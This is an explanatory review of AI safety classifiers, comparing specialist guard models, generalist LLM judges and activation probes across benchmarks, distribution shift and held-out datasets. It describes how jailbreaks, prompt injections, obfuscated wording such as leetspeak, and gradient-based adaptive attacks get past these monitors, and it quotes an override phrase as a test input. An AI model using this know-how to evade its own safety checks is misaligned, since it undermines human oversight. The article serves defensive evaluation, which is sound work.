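# Specialist and generalist safety classifiers under distribution shift and new attacks

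## What safety classifiers do and how their inputs change

A safety classifier is a program that labels a request to an AI system, or the system's reply, as harmful or harmless. Companies put these classifiers around the large language models behind chatbots and other products because some determined users can still get answers from a model trained to refuse harmful requests. Some classifiers are specialists, which developers train only for this job. Others are generalist judges, which are general-purpose language models such as GPT or Claude that are instructed to give a safety verdict but not trained for the task. Operators can compare how both kinds score on published test sets, but real traffic usually soon differs from a test set, and a classifier that worked last month can start to fail without anyone noticing.

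### Before and after the model

A jailbreak is a prompt worded or encoded so that a model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, sorts them partly by when they act. A classifier can check the prompt before the main model receives it, read the main model's internal state while it works, or check the reply afterwards. The classifier either allows the exchange or blocks it, in which case the user gets a stock refusal.

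*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduces Meta's classifier of that name with an example that shows why an operator might check both the user's input and the model's output. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America. The input check correctly lets the question through, since nothing in it is harmful. The main model then tells the user to go to the zoo and steal one. The output check evaluates the question and reply together and labels the reply unsafe as criminal planning, so the system withholds it. An input filter alone could not have caught the harmful reply.

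An input check has the advantage when a request is harmful from the start, because it can stop the request before the main model processes it. An output check has to wait for at least part of the reply. One variant of Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team, shortens the wait by classifying the reply token by token as it is generated (a token is a word or part of a word).

When an attack gets past the classifier, the main model may still refuse it. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the share of attacks that pass the classifier from the share that also draw a harmful answer from the main model. A product with a rather poor classifier can look safe by the second measure if its main model refuses most of the attacks that reach it.

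### How each kind reaches a verdict

The smallest specialists are text encoders, which turn a passage into numbers but cannot write one. A typical example is Prompt Guard, which Meta fine-tuned from mDeBERTa-v3-base, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That encoder has 86 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot has. It processes the whole passage at once, and a final layer converts the result into a score between 0 and 1 for each label. On the page for its successor, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, while a prompt that opens with an order to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000. The model handles 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises developers to split longer prompts into segments and scan them in parallel.

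Prompt Guard scores text for attacks, specifically jailbreaks and prompt injections. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in material a model processes and meant to override those of its user or developer. The score does not cover harmful subject matter as such, so a blunt request for help with a burglary would not count as an attack.

A guard model is a language model that developers have trained further on labelled prompts and responses to detect harmful subject matter. It answers a moderation instruction with a verdict in a fixed format. Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They collected 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, and used three quarters for training and the rest for testing. Llama Guard's first output token is "safe" or "unsafe". If the verdict is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories that the text violates. The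 same model classifies both user prompts and assistant responses, with a differently worded instruction for each.

A one-word verdict still carries a number, since a language model assigns a probability to every word it might produce next. *ShieldGemma* (2024), the paper on Google's guard models of that name, gives the conversion. The model reads a text, one rule, and the question whether the text breaks the rule, and has to answer Yes or No. The score is then

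score = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

where LL is the log-likelihood of each word and T and α are settings that flatten the score or pull it towards one half. With T = 1 and α = 0, the values behind Google's published results, this is just the probability of Yes divided by the combined probability of Yes and No. If the model puts 30% on Yes, 60% on No and the remainder on other words, the score is 0.33. The operator picks a threshold and flags everything above it. A low threshold catches more harmful text and also flags more harmless text.

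Other guard models use different formats. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) trained one model to judge whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Refusal needs its own label because a harmless response may or may not be a refusal. For example, when a user asks how to kill a Python process, an assistant may explain the command or may wrongly decline to assist with violence, and both replies are harmless. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard as having a third label between safe and unsafe, "controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ. Operators can choose between two thresholds by counting controversial items as unsafe in strict mode or as safe in loose mode.

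An activation probe reads numbers instead of text. While a language model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers for every token at every layer, its activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, took these from a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and trained small classifiers on them to spot prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. The simplest of these flags a prompt when

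σ( b + (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ ) > τ

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, w is a list of learned weights, n is the number of tokens, b is a constant, σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. Because the probe averages over all tokens, twenty suspicious tokens that would strongly affect the score of a forty-token prompt have almost no effect on the score of a forty-thousand-token prompt. One of the team's new designs therefore uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of the mean.

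Using a generalist judge involves no training step. The operator writes an instruction, appends the text in question, sends both to a general-purpose model and parses the reply for a verdict. The verdict is usually a yes or no without a score, so the operator has no threshold to adjust and can only reword the instruction, which sometimes changes the verdicts considerably. In one exception, Google's team obtained the probability of GPT-4's first token through OpenAI's interface and so could score GPT-4 in the same way as *ShieldGemma*. A free-text reply can also lack a verdict. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 safety classifiers from 17 developers, excluded such replies from the count. When a provider's own filter blocked a request, it counted the block as a "harmful" verdict.

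### A scale with no sharp line

Specialist and generalist judges are two ends of a scale, because every guard model begins as a general model and keeps some of its general knowledge. Llama Guard even receives its harm taxonomy, a list of harm categories with their definitions, as part of the input. To train it to follow that list, Inan and colleagues deleted the category that the text violated from the list in some training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe". A model that had only memorised what harmful text looks like would get those examples wrong.

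General models also label much of the data used to train specialist classifiers. GPT-4 labelled a large part of WildGuard's 86,759 training items, and when Rao and colleagues checked 500 of those labels against human annotators, the harm labels matched for 92% of prompts and 82% of responses. The Qwen team had several of its own general models vote on labels for Qwen3Guard's training data. A specialist trained this way partly learns to reproduce a general model's harm judgments, including the mistaken ones, so the two may share errors that comparing them cannot reveal.

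Policy-conditioned classifiers, which take the rules to be enforced as part of their input, fall between specialists and generalists. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two of them, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI fine-tuned both from its general gpt-oss models to take a policy and a piece of content, reason in writing about how the policy applies to the content, and give a conclusion. The company contrasts them with its older moderation classifiers, which are not given the policy and have to infer it from thousands of labelled examples.

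Model size also doesn't distinguish specialists from generalists. ShieldGemma, a specialist, has up to 27 billion parameters, while Ministral 3B, a general model with about 3 billion, ranks among the best detectors of harmful prompts in tests by Waibl and colleagues. Small models can also read definitions. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters that takes label names and descriptions as input alongside the text and scores all the labels in one pass, though only for the kinds of task it was built for.

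### What the scores mean

Five measures recur throughout the research. The detection rate, which many papers call recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that a classifier flags. The false-positive rate, or FPR, is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and detection rate (R), 2PR/(P + R), and is low whenever either of the two is low. AUC is the chance that a random harmful item gets a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC does not depend on a threshold, so it does not show whether a classifier's threshold is badly placed. For example, if every harmful item scores 0.4 and every harmless one scores 0.1, the AUC is 1, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags none of the harmful items.

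All five treat the test set's labels as correct, but those labels are less certain than the decimal scores suggest. The annotators of WildGuard's test set reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether a response was, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. Rao and colleagues then used the majority vote as the label.

Changing a classifier's threshold can affect F1 as much as changing the classifier. In strict mode, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 of 91.4 on the Aegis test set and 68.8 on OpenAI's moderation set; in loose mode, it has 76.0 and 81.3. The two datasets use different boundaries between harmful and harmless content, so each suits a different mode. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the model an average of 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, but that average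 uses the better mode for each benchmark. Averaging the same results with either mode fixed gives about 86, slightly below the rival. An operator facing new traffic does not know in advance which mode will suit it.

Precision and F1 also depend on how much of the material is harmful, which detection rate, FPR and AUC do not. In real use this dependence is severe. Suppose a service receives a million prompts and one in a thousand is harmful, so that there are 1,000 harmful prompts and 999,000 harmless ones. A classifier with a detection rate of 95% catches 950 of the harmful prompts. What the operator then sees depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate:

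| FPR | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 950 | 2,997 | 24% | 0.38 |
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 0.16 |
| 14% | 950 | 139,860 | 0.7% | 0.01 |

At a false positive rate of 0.3%, about one in four flags sent to a human reviewer would be a real case. At 14%, about one in 150 would be, and automatic blocking would turn away one in seven harmless users.

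The top and bottom rows correspond to results from Waibl and colleagues. The open model gpt-oss-120b, acting as a generalist judge, had an FPR of 0.3% on plain requests. On harmless requests wrapped in a jailbreak, the median FPR was 14.2% for generalist judges and 50.4% for dedicated attack detectors. Ordinary users seldom wrap their questions like that, so the bottom row is a worst case. The top row may understate the FPR, because the benchmark has only 300 harmless requests. A classifier that flags none of them could still have a true FPR of up to about 1% (the 95% upper bound). The middle row uses that 1% rate, and its precision is already almost two thirds lower than the top row's.

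Test sets hide all this because a large share of their items are harmful. In the plain-request set of Waibl and colleagues, 1,100 of 1,400 prompts are harmful. On that mix, a classifier with 95% detection and an FPR of 14% would have a precision of 96% and an F1 of 0.96, close to the 0.97 it would get at an FPR of 0.3%. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) shows the same effect. It reports a detector built on the small encoder BERT with an AUC of 0.994, a detection rate of 0.917, a precision of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.982. The last three figures imply that about one test prompt in six was an attack. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, the same detector's precision would be roughly 14%.

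### What can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers trained or tuned a classifier on and the data it receives in use. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it as any change in the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. This broad definition includes kinds of shift that behave differently.

In the simplest case, shown in the table above, the share of harmful items changes while harmful and harmless items each look the same as before. Statisticians call this label shift or prior-probability shift. An operator who knows the new share can correct for it, but the system may then abstain more often. *Available Guardrails* (2026) measured this tradeoff on CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, some of which are outside the assistant's scope. CLINC is not a safety dataset, but the same arithmetic applies. Out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of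 the evaluation pool. When they rose to 30%, the precision of the system's accepted answers fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting brought precision back to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests and abstained on the rest.

Often the inputs change while the correct label for any given input stays the same. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) defines this condition, called covariate shift, as a change in P(x) but not in P(y|x). A new source of data can cause it. For example, OpenAI's public moderation dataset consists of text from a web crawl, which doesn't read like chatbot prompts or replies. To test ShieldGemma on this dataset, Google's team had to present each text as a reply to an empty prompt. A new source can also stop a shortcut from working. A shortcut is a feature that predicted the label in the training data without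 making anything harmful.

New attack wording is another change of this type, but attackers make it deliberately. "How do I steal a tiger from a zoo?" and "H0w d0 1 st34l 4 t1g3r fr0m 4 z00?" mean the same thing and should get the same label. A classifier trained only on the plain spelling may have little basis for labeling the altered version correctly.

A new harm category changes the labels as well as the inputs. Llama Guard's original taxonomy has six categories, including violence, sexual content and criminal planning. It does not include copyright, but Qwen3Guard's taxonomy does. A request for the full text of a recent novel would have counted as safe in Llama Guard's training data, so an operator who adds copyright to the list is asking for a distinction that the model was not trained to make and was to some extent trained against. A request can also fall in a familiar category but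 use unfamiliar vocabulary. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, and hiding one misleads anyone who relies on the valuation. A guard model that does not know the term may fail to flag the request.

A new policy can change the correct label for an input without changing the input. A question about buying a tiger is safe under Llama Guard's rules, but an online marketplace that forbids trade in wild animals would want it flagged. Statisticians call this change in P(y|x), the probability of a label given an input, concept shift. *Shift Happens* describes it as hard to adapt to in general, because the relation between input and label has changed in an unknown way. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) gives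 this as one of two common reasons why safety classifiers fail in deployment, since they apply the policy from their training instead of the deployer's. The other reason is changing traffic.

Concept shift is also the hardest to notice from the outside, because monitoring the inputs doesn't help if they look the same. In the experiments of *Available Guardrails*, when the correct answers changed at a severity of 5%, even fresh labels restored precision only to 0.913, with coverage roughly halved. At 10%, the recalibrated system abstained on everything. A monitor limited to 2,000 probes detected only 11.3% of such shifts at 2.5% severity. An operator who rewrites a policy at least knows that the rules have changed, and can pass the new rules to a policy-conditioned classifier, which takes them as part of its input. The classifier then no longer has to give a new answer to an old input, though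 it still has to be tested to see whether it follows the new rule.

Changes in the traffic should be easier to detect, and some monitors try to do so without labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes one that tracks the classifier's scores over a sliding window and raises an alarm when their distribution moves away from a reference. The paper notes that its test used harmless text as the reference and mostly harmful prompts as the shifted data. An alarm may therefore reflect more harmful traffic without any loss of accuracy, and an operator would respond to those two changes in opposite ways.

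The changes described so far are fixed shifts, in which the data changes once and then stays the same, so a researcher can collect it, measure the drop in performance, retrain and measure again. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, changes the attack in response to what the classifier blocks. Most of last year's jailbreaks were written by people who never tried them against the classifier under test, so a detection rate on them measures performance under a fixed shift. Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out prompts that an algorithm had optimised against a particular target model and kept only standard examples of those techniques, so their jailbreak results also concern fixed shifts.

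*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* reports that fine-tuned safety classifiers missed 1% of jailbreaks built from templates and 3.3% of those from an attack that rewrites its prompt after each failure, though the tests limited that attack to a reduced number of attempts. The main threat the paper could demonstrate came from attacks that use the classifier's gradients. These attacks require access to the classifier's internals, which anyone can have when the weights are public. Microsoft's catalogue entry for Meta's first Prompt Guard, *Prompt Guard 86M*, lists among its limitations that the model "is not immune to adaptive attacks". Activation probes are also vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Kramár and colleagues made their probes much better on long prompts by using new designs and more varied training data, but reported no significant reduction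 in the success rate of adaptive attacks.

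## Accuracy on clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests

BELLS-O, the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, is the most thorough comparison of specialists and generalist judges without distribution shift, when requests are blunt, the harm categories are the usual ones and nobody is trying to fool the filter. The best classifiers of both kinds catch 93–96% of its harmful material, mostly with very few false alarms, and the specialists answer several times faster. But BELLS-O contains only requests whose harmfulness two people could agree on. Another comparison from 2026 consists largely of text near the dividing line between harmful and harmless, and some of the same models detect far less there, in one case 64 points less.

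### How BELLS-O compares the two kinds

The input test has 1,400 requests: 300 everyday ones and 100 for each of 11 harm categories, which range from chemical weapons and hacking to self-harm and academic cheating. For most categories, Waibl and colleagues wrote 30 requests themselves, took 40 from existing safety datasets and generated 30 with an uncensored language model. They paraphrased the generated requests to remove traces of the model's style. Two of the researchers had to approve every request as unambiguous.

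The output test has 1,300 machine-written request-reply pairs. It leaves out hate speech because those prompts are mostly statements, and model replies tend to express agreement without adding anything harmful. Quality control was lighter for this test, with one author reading 200 of the 1,000 harmful pairs.

Of the 33 systems in the benchmark, 24 were run on the input test and 23 on the output test. The rest were tested only on jailbreaks and prompt injections. Each guard model received inputs in its native format. The generalist judges all received the same short instruction to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for benign, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Almost every system was run five times. The results barely changed between runs, so the main uncertainty comes from the size of the test set.

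| Classifier | Kind | Detection, requests | FPR, requests | Detection, replies | FPR, replies | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (strict) | Specialist | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Generalist | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.72 |
| Ministral 3B | Generalist | 92.9% | 1.7% | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.43 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Specialist | 92.9% | 0.3% | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.17 |
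| GPT-5.2 | Generalist | 89.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.04 |

To decide whether such gaps are real, Waibl and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts that one classifier caught and the other missed. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 40 harmful requests that gpt-oss-120b missed, and gpt-oss-120b caught 23 that Qwen3Guard-8B missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would turn up about 4% of the time (p = 0.044). Because they were testing ten pairs, Waibl and colleagues required p below 0.005, so they report no significant difference. But the 95% interval for Qwen3Guard-8B's lead, before any correction for multiple tests, runs from 0.1 to 3.0 percentage points, so the specialist may well be slightly better.

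The near-tie also depends on how the instruction is worded. Waibl and colleagues tried three wordings on these same 1,400 requests. gpt-oss-120b was 95.5% accurate with the short wording, 91.8% with a longer one that mentioned usage policies, and 93.6% when the longer one also listed the 11 categories. With either longer wording, it would probably have fallen clearly behind Qwen3Guard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 74.5% with the short wording to 84.5% with either longer one. Waibl and colleagues kept the short wording for every generalist because it was neutral, but they note that it understates Claude's accuracy.

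The choice of model matters much more than whether it is a specialist or a generalist. The median specialist detects 89.0% of harmful requests and the median generalist 89.5%. Specialists range from 18.3% (ShieldGemma 2B) to 94.9%, and generalists from 61.9% (gpt-oss-20b, counting only the requests on which it gave a verdict) to 93.5%.

*GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) tested 13 models on 40 safety datasets and found that a general instruction-following model, without any fine-tuning, performed comparably to guard models of similar size. However, 19 of the datasets contain only harmful items, so they can't be used to measure false alarms. In the 2025 predecessor of BELLS-O, generalists outperformed the commercial specialists tested. Specialists may have caught up since then, but the test material also changed, so the three studies don't establish a trend.

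### Speed and cost

Speed might separate the leaders where accuracy doesn't. The median specialist was about five times as fast as the median generalist on these tests. Part of that gap comes from the test setup, because most of the specialists ran on a local graphics processor with no network delay, while the generalists answered over the internet. Among systems reached over the internet, the specialists were still about three times as fast. A generalist's 0.7 seconds may not matter for a chatbot that takes several seconds to reply, but the delay would add up for an agent that checks every step.

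Cost depends more on how the operator runs a classifier than on what kind it is. Checking a thousand requests with Qwen3Guard-8B costs $0.129 when a rented processor handles them one at a time, about twice the $0.064 for gpt-oss-120b at its provider's list price. Processing requests in large batches lowers Qwen3Guard-8B's cost to $0.004. At the same prices, an operator checking a million replies a day would pay roughly $950 for GPT-5.2, $107 for gpt-oss-120b and $11 for a batched Qwen3Guard-8B. The $11 assumes enough traffic to keep the processor busy. A small service that reserves a processor and leaves it idle most of the day would spend less by paying for a generalist per request.

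The models also differ in stability. In the repeated runs, GPT-5.2's detection rate for harmful requests was 4.3 percentage points lower than about six months earlier. Waibl and colleagues couldn't find the reason, though they had requested the same dated version both times. An operator who runs a guard model on its own machines controls the weights and the surrounding software, so it can rule out such changes.

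### What leaving out borderline cases does

Classifiers mostly score clearly harmful requests near 1 and clearly harmless ones near 0, with disputed requests in between. If a test leaves out the disputed requests, a wide range of thresholds gives nearly the same excellent result. The false-positive rates in BELLS-O roughly fit this pattern, with 23 of the 24 systems flagging at most 2.3% of the harmless requests. The exception was Lakera Guard, a commercial detector that also looks for attacks, which flagged 20.3%.

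In real use, false alarms come largely from borderline requests, such as a novelist's murder scene, a nurse's question about lethal doses, or an angry joke. Because BELLS-O tests only clear cases, its results don't show how often Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-120b would block these users. Waibl and colleagues expect borderline requests to raise the false-positive rates of both specialist and generalist classifiers and to narrow the gap between them without reversing it, but they did not measure this.

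Selecting unambiguous requests also did not remove every disagreement about what counts as harm. The hardest category on average was "Integrity & Quality", which covers plagiarism, academic dishonesty and spam; one request is for ways to exploit a colleague's technical ignorance to steal their ideas. Llama Guard 4 flagged 47% of the requests in that category, and Qwen3Guard-8B flagged 88%. Qwen3Guard's taxonomy covers such requests under a broad heading for unethical but legal acts. A classifier whose policy permits them scores lower for following that policy.

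### A test made largely of borderline text

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) report much worse results in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. They sorted 79,331 texts into eight harm categories, using a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and ran 14 open models on them. Qwen3Guard-4B had the highest detection rate, at 84.0%. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, missed 67% of the harmful texts, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed 75%. Harsh and colleagues conclude that many widely used guards are dangerously lenient and that larger models are no safer.

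The data supports a much weaker conclusion. About 85% of the texts, including every harmless one, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments from the web. Its labels come from Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer. Harsh and colleagues counted a text as harmful if the highest of seven toxicity scores exceeded 0.5. When they tried a cut-off of 0.4, the collection had 51,102 harmful texts, and at 0.6 it had 13,589. The 37,513 texts between those cut-offs make up 56% of the collection, and a small change in their Perspective scores would have reversed their labels. Bassani and Sanchez had excluded RealToxicityPrompts from their benchmark because its labels were automatic.

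Harsh and colleagues write that they evaluated only prompts, so some labels may also be based on text that the guards were not given. The toxicity score averages the scores of a fragment and its continuation, and the human labels in BeaverTails, the second-largest source, apply to conversations that include a reply.

They rank the models by detection rate because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. By that rule, a program that flagged everything would come first, and its F1 of 0.71 would be higher than that of eight of the 14 models. Qwen3Guard-4B's published precision implies that it flagged about 46% of the harmless texts, so an operator could hardly deploy it in that setting on similar traffic.

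The claim about size is weak too. The correlation between model size and detection rate was 0.21 (p = 0.48), which is no evidence of a relationship in either direction, and the models also differ in maker, training data and policy. BELLS-O has a cleaner comparison within one model family, Qwen3Guard, which detects 92.7% of harmful requests with 0.6 billion parameters and 94.9% with 8 billion.

Harsh and colleagues also write that general-purpose guard models outperform specialised ones. They use "general-purpose" for guards trained to cover many harms, such as Qwen3Guard, and "specialised" for models trained for a single job, such as MetaHateBERT, which detects hate speech. One of the 14 models is a politeness classifier. None is a general language model prompted to act as a judge, so the study provides no evidence on whether an operator should use one.

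### Why one model gets such different scores

Six guard models appear in both comparisons, apparently in the same versions. The false-positive rates in the last column follow from the precision and detection rates that Harsh and colleagues tabulate. (Their plotted confusion matrices disagree with those tables for every model except Qwen3Guard, and imply higher rates.)

| Guard model | Detection, BELLS-O requests | FPR, BELLS-O requests | Detection, NIST-based set | FPR, NIST-based set |
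|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 93.1% | 0.3% | 68.8% | 25% |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.5% | 0.3% | 73.8% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% | 24.9% | 7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 87.6% | 0.1% | 77.3% | 31% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70.4% | 2.0% | 33.3% | 11% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 45.5% | 12% |

Much of the difference comes from what the labels mean. A rude or profane fragment can score high for toxicity without asking for anything dangerous, and a guard for chatbots may have no rule against it. Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of the blunt, harmful requests from HarmBench but only 22% of the fragments labelled harmful from RealToxicityPrompts. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 81% and 20%, respectively. Raising the toxicity cut-off for labelling fragments harmful from 0.3 to 0.7 increased Qwen3Guard-4B's detection rate from 71% to 92% and cut its precision from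 97% to 34%, even though its verdicts stayed the same.

Label noise can't be the whole explanation, since gpt-oss-safeguard also caught only 36% of the BeaverTails items, which people labelled. Qwen3Guard-4B doesn't do well on all blunt requests. It caught all the HarmBench requests but only 55% of those from StrongREJECT, a similar set on which five other guards caught every request. Harsh and colleagues suggest a dataset-specific bias but don't identify it.

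The strictness setting has its largest effect near the dividing line between harmful and harmless requests. Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts as harmful. Counting them as safe would have lowered its detection rate from 84.0% to 46.8% and its rank from first to tenth, but it would also have cut its false-positive rate from 46% to about 7%. On the clear-cut requests in BELLS-O, switching from strict to loose mode lowers the 8B version's detection rate from 94.9% to 82.3%, a drop one-third as large. Strict mode already raises no false alarms on these requests, so an operator has no reason to choose loose mode for them. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 8B version an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode.

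The Qwen team's method for building the "controversial" label helps explain these swings. In the team's early experiments, doubling the share of safe examples in the training data changed some of the model's borderline verdicts from unsafe to safe. The team then trained pairs of models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples and labeled the items on which they disagreed as controversial. A controversial item is thus one whose verdict depends on the training mixture. Other guard models presumably have such borderline items too, but most of them give only a yes or no verdict.

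A guard model may also score poorly because the test prompt differs from the format it was trained on. GuardReasoner was trained to reason before giving a verdict, but Harsh and colleagues used a simplified prompt that asked for one word, and it caught 51% of the harmful texts. For gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies whatever policy it receives, they wrote a separate policy for each NIST category. Their paper doesn't include these policies, so readers can't check whether the low score reflects the model or the policies.

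ShieldGemma 2B detected 3% of the hate speech in BELLS-O and 65% in the NIST-based set, although it is designed to detect hate speech. It checks a text against one supplied rule at a time, so differences in the rules could explain the gap, but neither paper establishes the cause. The code that extracts a model's verdict can also affect its score. ThinkGuard, another guard model, gained nine points on the BELLS-O requests between two evaluations, mainly because Waibl and colleagues had changed that code.

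Many settings can change a ranking, so it matters who chose them. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the company's Granite Guardian models ranked highest on GuardBench, scoring 85% and 86% against 82% for the best rival. The European Commission's research centre created GuardBench, so the test is independent of IBM. However, its datasets are public, and a developer can train on similar material. On BELLS-O, which uses many new requests, Granite Guardian still does well, though significantly worse than Qwen3Guard-8B.

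Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, runs a guardrail benchmark in partnership with NVIDIA, the maker of Nemotron Safety Guard. Waibl and colleagues mention another index whose publisher sells guardrails and lists its own products at the top of most categories. Such rankings may be accurate, but a sponsor can influence the choice of datasets, thresholds and formats. BELLS-O is stronger evidence because its authors sell no guard model and publish the false-positive rate next to every detection rate.

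## How much accuracy falls on datasets held out of training

Researchers usually test a classifier by shuffling all their labelled prompts, training it on most of them and testing it on the rest. The test prompts are new to the classifier, but they come from the same sources as the training prompts, often in the same format and by the same authors. When researchers keep a whole source out of training instead, scores nearly always fall. Detection drops by five points in one experiment and by more than 90 in another. Most of these experiments test activation probes. The best-known result on guard models is harder to interpret than it looks.

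### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Many public datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses 17 datasets for testing, of which six are entirely harmful and five entirely harmless. A classifier that recognises the format of such a dataset can label every prompt in it correctly without having learned anything about harm. A random split can't reveal this, because every format in the test set also appears in the training set.

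Leave-one-dataset-out testing, or LODO, removes that advantage. Suppose a researcher has three datasets of 100 prompts each. A contains blunt harmful commands, B contains harmless office emails, and C contains chat messages, half of them harmful. After a random split, a classifier can simply flag whatever looks like A and pass whatever looks like B. If it also gets 80% of the chat messages right, its accuracy is 93%. LODO takes three rounds, here with invented results:

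1. Train on B and C, then test on A. The only harmful examples in training are chat messages, so the classifier has to recognise harm in a new format. It catches 60%.
2. Train on A and C, then test on B. It passes 90% of the emails.
3. Train on A and B, then test on C. The classifier has learned to tell commands from emails, which doesn't help with chat messages. It gets 50% right, no better than guessing.

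The average is 67%, for the same method on the same 300 prompts. In general, the result for dataset Dᵢ is

LODOᵢ = Metric(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and Metric is whatever score the researcher wants.

On dataset A, accuracy is the same as the detection rate, and on B it is 100% minus the false-positive rate. AUC requires both harmful and harmless items, so Fomin pools the scores from all the rounds. However, each round produces a different classifier, and their scores may not be on the same scale, so pooled AUC can fall even if each classifier would separate harmful from harmless prompts well on its own.

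### What the probes lost

Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them harmful, and merged two for the leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) rounds. The classifiers were linear probes on the activations of four language models. For comparison, Fomin also ran ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which splits the prompts at random and tests each one once.

| Model | AUC, random split | AUC, LODO |
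|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports that AUC falls by 8.0 to 16.5 points from a random split to leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, although the AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9. With Llama-3.1-8B, a random harmless prompt is scored as more harmful than a random harmful one in 0.4% of pairs after a random split and in 8.8% under LODO, which is an AUC of 0.912. A partial run on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B gave a LODO AUC of 0.910, so a bigger model didn't help.

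Six of the datasets come with an official test split, which allows a comparison of accuracy on each of them for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Harmful share | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (prompt injections) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
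| Enron (office emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset (prompt injections) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard (manipulated context) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The probe's error rate on jayavibhav rose from about one prompt in 18 to almost one in three when that dataset was held out of training. On Enron, where every flag is a false alarm, the share of ordinary emails it flagged rose from fewer than 1% to 17%. The change on safeguard is small, and the change on deepset amounts to about three of the 116 prompts in its test split. The two accuracy columns don't use exactly the same prompts, because Fomin computed the LODO figures on samples capped at roughly 10,000 per dataset.

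Single-class datasets make the shortcut easiest, but they don't account for the whole gap. On five datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts, Fomin found an average loss of 12.5 points. (A sixth, BIPIA, is 95% harmful, and Fomin left it out as an outlier.)

An operator can't predict the drop in accuracy on one dataset from the drop on a similar one. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but 42.8% of HarmBench, though both consist of harmful requests. It also caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of instructions hidden in tool outputs, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

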